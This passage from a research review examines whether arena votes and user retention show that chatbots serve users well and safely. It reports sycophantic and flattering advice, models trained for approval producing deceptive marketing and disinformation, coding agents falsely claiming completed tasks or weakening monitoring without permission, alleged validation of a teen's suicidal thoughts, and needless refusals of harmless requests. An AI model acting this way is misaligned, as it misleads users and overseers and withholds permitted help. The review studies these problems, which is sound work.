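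Anthropic still publishes a sycophancy score. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of recent releases, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, in about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. Anthropic's figures have no margins of error and don't measure how often flattery occurs in everyday use, but outsiders could use them to notice if the next update is much worse. OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT's current default models include no such figure.

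## Do users return to the assistants they vote for, and does returning mean they are better served?

No published study seems to compare a model's arena rank with how many of its users return. Researchers know more about whether returning users are better served. Developers can train a chatbot to bring more people back, and some of the changes that do this probably make it better. But people also choose to keep talking to an assistant because it makes them feel understood, whether or not its advice is better.

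### What usage can show

Day-30 retention, a common measure of retention, is the share of new users who use the product 30 days after their first conversation. Conversation length is usually the average number of messages a user sends per session. Market share is a model's portion of all use, counted in requests, money or tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write).

| Measure | Why it might rise if the assistant is good | Why else it might rise |
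|---|---|---|
| Retention | It keeps solving people's problems | Habit, attachment or the lack of an alternative |
| Conversation length | People find it absorbing or give it more to do | Its first answers fail, or it prolongs the chat |
| Market share | Customers compared several models and preferred it | It is cheap, fast or the default |

Each measure can also fall because the assistant helped. Someone who gets a correct answer straight away may send fewer messages than someone whose program keeps crashing. A person who used a chatbot to prepare for a job interview may have no reason to come back once she has the job.

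The exact definition of engagement also matters, because some averages rise when users leave. Nie and colleagues, who trained chat characters at Meta, measured the "depth" of engagement as average use among people who used the product at all that week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 keen users send 20 messages each and 50 casual users send 2 each, for an average of 11. If a new model causes half the casual users to leave and changes nothing else, the average rises to 14, although total use has fallen and nobody likes the product more. Meta also tracked "breadth", roughly how much of the week the average user was active, which would fall in this example.

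### Who could compare votes with retention

The companies that run chat products hold most of the data. OpenAI and Google know which version of a model each user had and whether that user came back, and they receive the arena results of the variants they test. Outsiders rarely see both. In the April 2025 trials of GPT-4o, users reportedly preferred the sycophantic version and came back more often when they had it, but those preferences came from ChatGPT rather than an arena.

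Arena collects votes but can't see whether voters go on to use the model they voted for elsewhere. Scale AI's voters also use its app for ordinary conversations, so Scale could check whether people who vote for a rival model later choose it, provided they learn its name.

The closest public data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to models made by many companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. They found that some early groups of users stayed with a model far longer than later arrivals did, which they call the "glass slipper" effect. Those early users may have had a need that the model fitted unusually well. But they may also have built software around it that was a nuisance to change, or have been keener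 from the start.

OpenRouter's customers also don't seem to compare models very often. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. The developers of the others may have tested several models before choosing one, but the people using those applications may not know which model answers them. Comparing arena rank with OpenRouter market share would therefore be a weak test of whether people return to the models they vote for.

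### The Chai experiments

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest published case of training for retention. It describes experiments on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Most of the researchers worked for the company behind the app. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels, and it was weak by today's standards.

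The researchers left the chatbot unchanged and added a filter. For each message, GPT-J wrote four replies, and a small reward model picked the one to show. They trained three reward models on records of earlier conversations. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version and to an unfiltered chatbot, and followed everyone for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the unfiltered chatbot.

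| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| accept the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users returned on day 30 without a filter, a 30.3% increase would mean about 13% returned with one. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two filters may be equally good, but the gap between +12.1% and +30.3% is probably real.

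The filter that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company that used conversation length as a quick substitute for retention would have picked the wrong filter. Requests for a new reply fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so the removal of bad replies doesn't explain why some filters improved retention more than others. Something else about the replies must have mattered, but the experiment doesn't show what it was.

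The retention gains grew during the month, so they didn't come only from a better first impression. Explicit approval was a much less useful training signal. When the app asked people to rate a reply, they gave it the maximum of four stars 84.3% of the time. A filter trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be chance, while one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Filtering out replies that people disliked seems to have helped more than selecting the ones they rated highest.

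Conversation length also depended on things other than the replies. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether users benefited, such as whether they became less lonely, slept worse or wished they had spent the time differently. Their stated aim was to entertain, and returning is fairly good evidence of that because people don't usually go back to something boring. It would be much weaker evidence that an assistant gives good medical or financial advice. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of a few results, although the main retention figures are complete.

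### Meta's chat characters

Meta later trained for engagement on a larger scale. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues released eight versions of the model behind the company's chat characters and compared each with the existing version in a seven-day A/B test. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the clearest failure. Meta's reward model predicted that version 12 would win 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on users' conversations, equivalent to a lead of about 150 points on Arena's scale. But in the A/B test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testing, the predicted win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against the reward model, and decided to keep predicted win rates below 65% in future.

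The case shows that a live trial can expose a problem that predicted votes don't reveal. Developers who use an automated judge to estimate how a variant will do in an arena could miss such problems too. Because no humans cast those winning votes, the case doesn't show that a model can win real votes by a wide margin and still lose users.

Training for engagement had mixed effects on quality. Shortly before launch, version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 66.6% on a test of basic programming. Meta's ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 68.0% and 86.0%, respectively. But the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. In users' conversations, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% by version 15.

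Someone who wants to talk to a fictional character will probably consider that a good trade. The loss in mathematics may have come from the mix of training data rather than the pursuit of engagement. But the example shows that a product can keep more users while its model gets worse at tasks they rarely use it for.

### Choosing a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. All the AI conversations used GPT-4o, with different instructions for each version. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. The researchers had to run the neutral version's answers through the model again to remove validating language.

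The experiment most like an arena had 500 participants. Each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of the three versions, which were labelled Models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Usefulness doesn't seem to be what set the sycophantic version apart, though this doesn't prove that all three gave equally good advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional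 support, boosting their self-esteem and making them feel certain, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

The three options were rather artificial, however, because the researchers designed none of them to agree with people only when they were right. The neutral version withheld agreement even from people who were right, so some of the 54.6% may have wanted support that their situation justified. Choosing a version after three exchanges is also more like voting than like returning for weeks.

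In another experiment, which lasted three weeks, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to a group that used no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After their sessions, people with the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than the neutral group, and rated the conversations as more helpful. Their sense of being understood also grew faster over the three weeks than the neutral group's did, although the assistant remembered nothing from one session to the next.

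Outside the conversations, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became nearly as willing to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask friends and family. However, they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their emotional well-being was no different.

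The drop of 0.19 points is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. But the session ratings did not show the drop, and a company that looked only at those ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better for its users.

This experiment can't show which version would retain the most users in a real product, because the researchers paid participants a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. About 84% of the participants with an assistant completed them, with no significant difference between versions.

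### Keeping or changing a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave people a choice that could have consequences, and found no demand for extra sycophancy. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or what tax someone owed. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot on some decisions, with one instructed to be more sycophantic on others, and with no chatbot on the rest. Either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 produced the answers, and participants didn't know which.

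After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of these choices counted. People chose to keep their chatbot 65% of the time. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to keep the more sycophantic one, and they rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

The 1.5-point drop could be due to chance. Based on the published standard error, the true effect is probably between a drop of about 3 points and no change. The result is weak evidence that people disliked the extra sycophancy but good evidence that they didn't strongly prefer it, at least in this setting. The stakes were low, because even a choice that counted would only affect another short chat.

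The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Talking to the ordinary chatbot still made people's decisions less extreme, reducing the gap between those who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. Of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

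The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how extreme the decisions were. It seems to have reduced errors less than the ordinary chatbot did and made people more certain of their answers, although the difference in errors was not significant in every version of the analysis. So the extra flattery probably made people slightly worse off, and they had little or no desire to avoid it.

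The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a supportive assistant with two that withheld support, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable assistant with an even more agreeable one. People may want some validation but see no benefit in more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users like. In their test of 54 other models with the same opening messages, every model mostly supported the user's leaning, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy.

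The subject probably also matters. Someone describing a quarrel with her sister wants sympathy more than someone calculating a tax bill does. Voters might therefore reward validation more in an arena with many personal questions than in one where most people ask about code.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing it as the loss of a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again. These users clearly wanted to return to the model, but it is less clear whether it had served them well or whether its flattery had made them attached to it.

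They could have lost something valuable even if GPT-5 was the better model. A novelist who had spent months learning how to get good dialogue out of GPT-4o would have to start again. Feeling understood can also be a benefit in itself, particularly for someone who uses a chatbot for company.

Other evidence is also consistent with attachment as an explanation. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than the GPT-4o it replaced, so people who missed being flattered had a reason to complain. The GPT-4o experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can feel increasingly understood within three weeks, even by a version that doesn't flatter them.

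People without a history with GPT-4o didn't favour it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who didn't know which model they had were 5.6 points more likely to keep GPT-5.2 than GPT-4o, and they found GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable. Voters on Scale's arena had also ranked GPT-5 Chat first when the ratings controlled for style, soon after GPT-4o's loyal users had asked for the older model back. This suggests that much of the loyalty depended on long use, the kind of conversation or the name, and a blind comparison of short answers doesn't capture any of these. But GPT-5.2 is a later model than the one that replaced GPT-4o, and three-minute chats about money are a poor test of how well a model serves as a companion.

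The protests also came from a small share of ChatGPT's users. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still several hundred thousand people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers could select it and they had to pick it from a menu.

The episode is good evidence that people can become strongly attached to a particular model, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI could have learned more by restoring GPT-4o to a random half of those who asked for it. A month later, it could have compared the two groups' finished work and life satisfaction, and tested whether they still preferred GPT-4o's answers when they didn't know which model had written them.

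### Why retention is still useful evidence

People tend to abandon tools that fail them. A programmer voting in an arena may choose an elegant answer without ever running the code, but one who uses the assistant at work will discover that the code doesn't run, and will switch if this happens often enough. Retention therefore depends on more than an appealing first answer, and can reflect mistakes that arena voters have no time to notice.

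Some evidence suggests that people seek help where they benefit from it. Conlon and Schwardmann let participants say in advance whether they wanted to discuss a decision with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later decision. Participants asked for help more often on questions with a correct answer, and on decisions where they later rated the chat as more useful. Users also spent more time with Meta's characters while the characters became better at following instructions and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

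Longer use also matters because an assistant can behave differently once it knows the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models a summary of each student, like the memory profiles in commercial products, and asked for personal advice. Agreement that an automated judge considered excessive rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. Anonymous battles miss this extra agreement. Retention covers the longer use in which it appears, but could rise because of it if users enjoy hearing that they are right.

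Retention is weakest as evidence of good service when people can't tell that an assistant has failed them. Broken code is obvious, but someone who ends a friendship on bad advice may never learn that a conversation would have saved it. Retention is also a poor measure of whether users would have been better off with an assistant they never tried.

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health support chatbot Ash, compares versions of Ash's instructions mainly by how many users return the next day. Before choosing a winner, it excludes any version that has become worse on its tests of safety or sycophancy. *SAGE* (2026), which describes the method, defends retention partly by arguing that longer-term clinical benefit can be measured only if enough users come back.

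That is a sensible reason to require some retention, but not to keep maximising it. Someone who felt better after one conversation and didn't need another the next day would count against the version that helped her. To avoid this, Slingshot would have to ask some of the people who left how they were doing.

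## Are models that win votes safer?

Winning votes is weak evidence that a model is safe. Arena's voters usually mark a model down for refusing a request, even when the request looks illegal. People also tend to like advice that flatters them, and someone who gives a model a task may never find out that it lied about finishing.

In this section, a safe model is one that doesn't help people harm others, doesn't harm its user with false or flattering advice, and behaves honestly as an agent (when it carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line). A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may reliably refuse to explain how to make a weapon but still tell a man he is right to stop taking his medication.

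### How voters treat refusals

Models seldom win votes when they refuse to answer. Findeis and colleagues measured a strength of only −0.05 for refusing, but that is partly because refusals are rare.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) started with the 57,477 Arena votes that Huang and colleagues also used, and kept the 49,938 conversations with a single exchange. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. It was 88% accurate on answers held back for testing. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, legality or decency, from technical refusals, where the model lacks the information or ability. It also identified disclaimers, where the model mentions an ethical concern but attempts the task anyway.

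| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of battles against a model that answered normally, and technical refusals won 13%. Answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of such battles. Their overall win rate was higher, at 38%, probably because some of their opponents refused outright.

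These figures give a rough estimate of how much refusals lower a model's rating. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer scores about 0.52 on average and an ethical refusal about 0.29. A model that refused 3% of requests on ethical grounds, close to the average in this data, would therefore be rated about 5 points lower than an equally good model that never did. At 10%, the gap would be about 16 points. Pasch's regression, which adjusts for the two models and other features of their answers, implies gaps about 50% larger.

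Some refusals deserve to lose. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for violence, illegal activity and similar content, had not flagged 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Many of those prompts asked for things like lighthearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. A voter who marks a model down for refusing to write a harmless joke is right to do so, and a developer who responds by cutting such refusals has improved the model. (An unflagged prompt isn't always harmless, however, because the tool misses some cases.)

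Voters were a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when the tool had flagged the prompt. These refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged ones. On prompts flagged as illicit, refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won (34% compared with 15%). The rest were ties, many of which may be battles in which both models refused.

Arena voting very likely penalises refusals, because the person who votes is also the person who made the request. If someone asks for help with a fraud, a refusal benefits the intended victim, who doesn't get a vote. More votes, or more expert voters, wouldn't correct this.

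A developer can recover some of the lost votes by refusing more helpfully. Pasch found that ethical refusals one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but no usable instructions caused less than half as many negative perceptions as flat refusals. Whether such a reply is safe depends on the request. Explaining in general terms how phishing emails work helps people recognise them, but for some weapons even general information could help an attacker.

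### Refusals outside the arena

Refusals can also make people stop using a chatbot, at least for that conversation. This is hard to measure because people who make risky requests may differ from other users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets around the problem by using the randomness in how models write. Given nearly identical prompts, the same model will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer, so he could compare what the users did next. He estimated

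τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | the model refused]

where Y(1) is 1 if the user sends another message after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. E is the average over the conversations in which the model refused.

Thirteen sets of conversations were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six sets showed no clear effect, and for GPT-4.1-mini the estimate was practically zero. One of the six had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request.

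The method assumes that, once the prompts match, chance decides which users get a refusal. But a difference in wording that the matching missed could affect both whether the model refuses and how the user behaves. If the estimates are roughly right, a company that wants longer conversations has some of the same incentive to refuse less as one that wants votes.

### False and flattering advice

Sometimes a model should decline to answer because it doesn't know. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people who saw these explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who saw no refusals. Training on ratings like these would reward a model for inventing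 an answer instead of admitting it doesn't know.

Arena's penalty for technical refusals suggests the same thing, but it is harder to interpret. If one model says it can't solve a puzzle and the other solves it, the second deserves to win, but Pasch's data don't show how often the winning answer was correct.

Flattering advice can also do harm when it contains no factual error. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. The 2025 preprint describes two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they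 rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The researchers assigned the models at random, so the difference in sycophancy probably caused these effects. But they measured what people intended to do, usually straight after reading or chatting, rather than what people later did. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks and found only a small drop in satisfaction with real-world social interactions. The evidence for harm to people's judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence for lasting harm to their relationships.

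Making a model sound warmer may be enough to make its advice less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and tested them on factual questions, medical problems and conspiracy theories. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Versions trained to sound colder did not lose accuracy in this way, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would probably have missed the problem.

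A friendly model can still be reliable. The researchers trained for warmth without also rewarding accuracy, but a developer can do both. Isley and colleagues found that tact doesn't require a softer verdict. The risk is greater when a developer makes a model warmer to win votes and checks only whether it wins them.

People may also have trouble telling empathy from flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people in three studies to rate chatbots in conversations with someone else. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic to participants also tended to seem more empathetic. The researchers divide sycophancy into excitement, which participants viewed favourably; obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please), which they viewed unfavourably; and uncritical agreement, which drew mixed reactions. A developer who reduced the obvious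 flattery but kept the agreement might therefore lose little approval, although the advice would be no better.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm

The most serious claims about harm to users come from lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in California. They allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI designed the product to encourage emotional dependence and rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths by suicide.

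OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In its reply to the lawsuit, it argued that he had evaded its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The complaint and the reply are the parties' own accounts and don't establish what caused his death. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

That weakness is relevant to arenas even if OpenAI isn't liable, because most arena votes follow a single exchange. A model whose behaviour gets worse after hundreds of messages could win those votes without anyone seeing the problem. The lawsuits don't show that OpenAI's use of votes or thumbs ratings contributed to the alleged harm.

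### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when a model learns to win people over. They trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In each task, models competed for an audience's approval and learned from the results. One method was to fine-tune a model on the winning messages. El and Zou also used a language model to check the messages for false or harmful content.

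| Task | Change in approval | Change in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3% in sales | +14.0% in deceptive marketing |
| Elections | +4.9% in vote share | +22.3% in disinformation, +12.5% in populist rhetoric |
| Social media | +7.5% in engagement | +188.6% in disinformation, +16.3% in promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative changes. An increase of 188.6% nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but if 2% of posts contained it at the start, fewer than 6% would afterwards. Misconduct increased even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

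However, a language model played the customers, voters and readers, so nobody bought a product and found that the pitch had misrepresented it. Real people know things about the world that a simulated customer may not, and some would check the claims, though they might also be easier to fool in other ways. The experiment shows that approval and misrepresentation can rise together when the judge sees only the message, but its percentages don't predict what would happen on Arena.

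Arena answers also differ in purpose from sales pitches, since a seller may gain from misleading the customer, while a model answering a coding question can usually win by getting the code right. The simulations are most relevant to requests where the voter can't check the answer, which is also where Wen and colleagues' judges made their mistakes.

### Arena's Alignment Index

In October 2026 Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks models by how honestly they behave as agents. It covers 27 models and more than 90,000 agent sessions. According to UA.News, it counts unauthorised actions, facts or statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have completed a task.

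The sessions come from Agent Mode, in which Arena's visitors give a model a whole job, such as debugging a program or researching a report. Arena ranks agents without pairwise votes. It assigns a model to each session at random, records how the session went, and compares each model's average result with the average across all models:

effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across all models

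As a hypothetical example, if agents falsely claim to have finished in 2% of sessions on average but in 1% with model m, then m reduces false claims by one percentage point. Arena published this method for its general agent ranking, and the Alignment Index presumably uses a similar one with different outcomes.

Random assignment is a strength of arena data because it gives every model a similar mix of tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding transcripts and found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. But it warns against comparing models, because each had handled a different, non-random set of tasks. A model given harder tasks would have failed more often and so had more opportunities to oversell its success.

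Because such misconduct is rare, Arena needs many sessions to rank models by it. Dividing 90,000 sessions equally among the 27 models would give each about 3,300. With a misconduct rate of 1.8%, two models' rates would have to differ by about 0.6 percentage points before we could be confident of their order. The index can therefore distinguish a model at 1.8% from one at 3%, but not from one at 2%. Any errors in detecting misconduct would add to this uncertainty.

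A separate measure of honesty is useful because Arena's general agent ranking relies heavily on how users react. At launch, three of its five signals were based on user reactions: whether the user marked the task a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, and whether the user accepted the agent's corrections. The other two were how quickly the agent recovered from command-line errors and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. If an agent falsely reports that every test passed and the user believes it, the lie may improve the agent's score on the first two signals.

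Arena reports that when agents fail to do everything a user asked, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, they present the work as finished when they could have told the user about the gap, which Arena calls "bluffing". It also finds that agents that push back against a user usually sound firm but give way under further pressure. This resembles the sycophancy that SycEval measures in ordinary chat, although there is nothing wrong with giving way to a good argument.

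It isn't clear whether the index agrees with the votes. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking that UA.News describes, while Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth and Claude Fable ninth. In the June 2026 vote ratings quoted earlier, two Claude Opus models were above GPT-5.5. But the lists are four months apart, cover different models and involve different kinds of work. Measuring the agreement would require vote ratings from the same date for all 27 models.

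Arena also sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks, so a paying customer's models may well lead the new index. That wouldn't show that Arena favoured them, but outsiders can't check a judgement about whether an agent lied as easily as a vote count, because they would have to read the session and decide what the user had authorised. Arena could make its results easier to trust by letting independent researchers review a random sample of sessions, including some it had not flagged.

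### Comparing arena rank with safety

None of these studies tests whether models with a higher arena rank are safer. A researcher could start by comparing Arena's ratings with the results of *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty and manipulation. It found a general factor, meaning that models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. A single safety score might therefore be more meaningful than a single sycophancy score, since syco-bench's four tests were only weakly related.

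The comparison would still be hard to interpret, mainly because capable models tend to do well on both measures. Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. The French arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose that a safety test has a correlation of 0.6 with the same index, and that safety and votes have nothing in common apart from capability. In a simple linear model, the correlation between arena rank and safety would then be

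0.717 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

A company could cite that 0.43 as evidence that voters choose safe models, even though no voter had considered safety and optimising for votes had made no model safer.

Refusals could hide a relationship between Arena rank and safety. If a safety test gives credit for declining harmful requests, cautious models will score higher on it but lose votes. This would lower the correlation, while capability would raise it, so the two effects could cancel out. A test that also penalised needless refusals would give a different result for the same models.

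The model on Arena may also behave differently from the consumer product. Providers choose the system prompt for their Arena entries, while a consumer app can add its own instructions, content filters and memory of the user. To find out whether the winning model is safe, researchers therefore have to test the version that won the votes, with the same system prompt.
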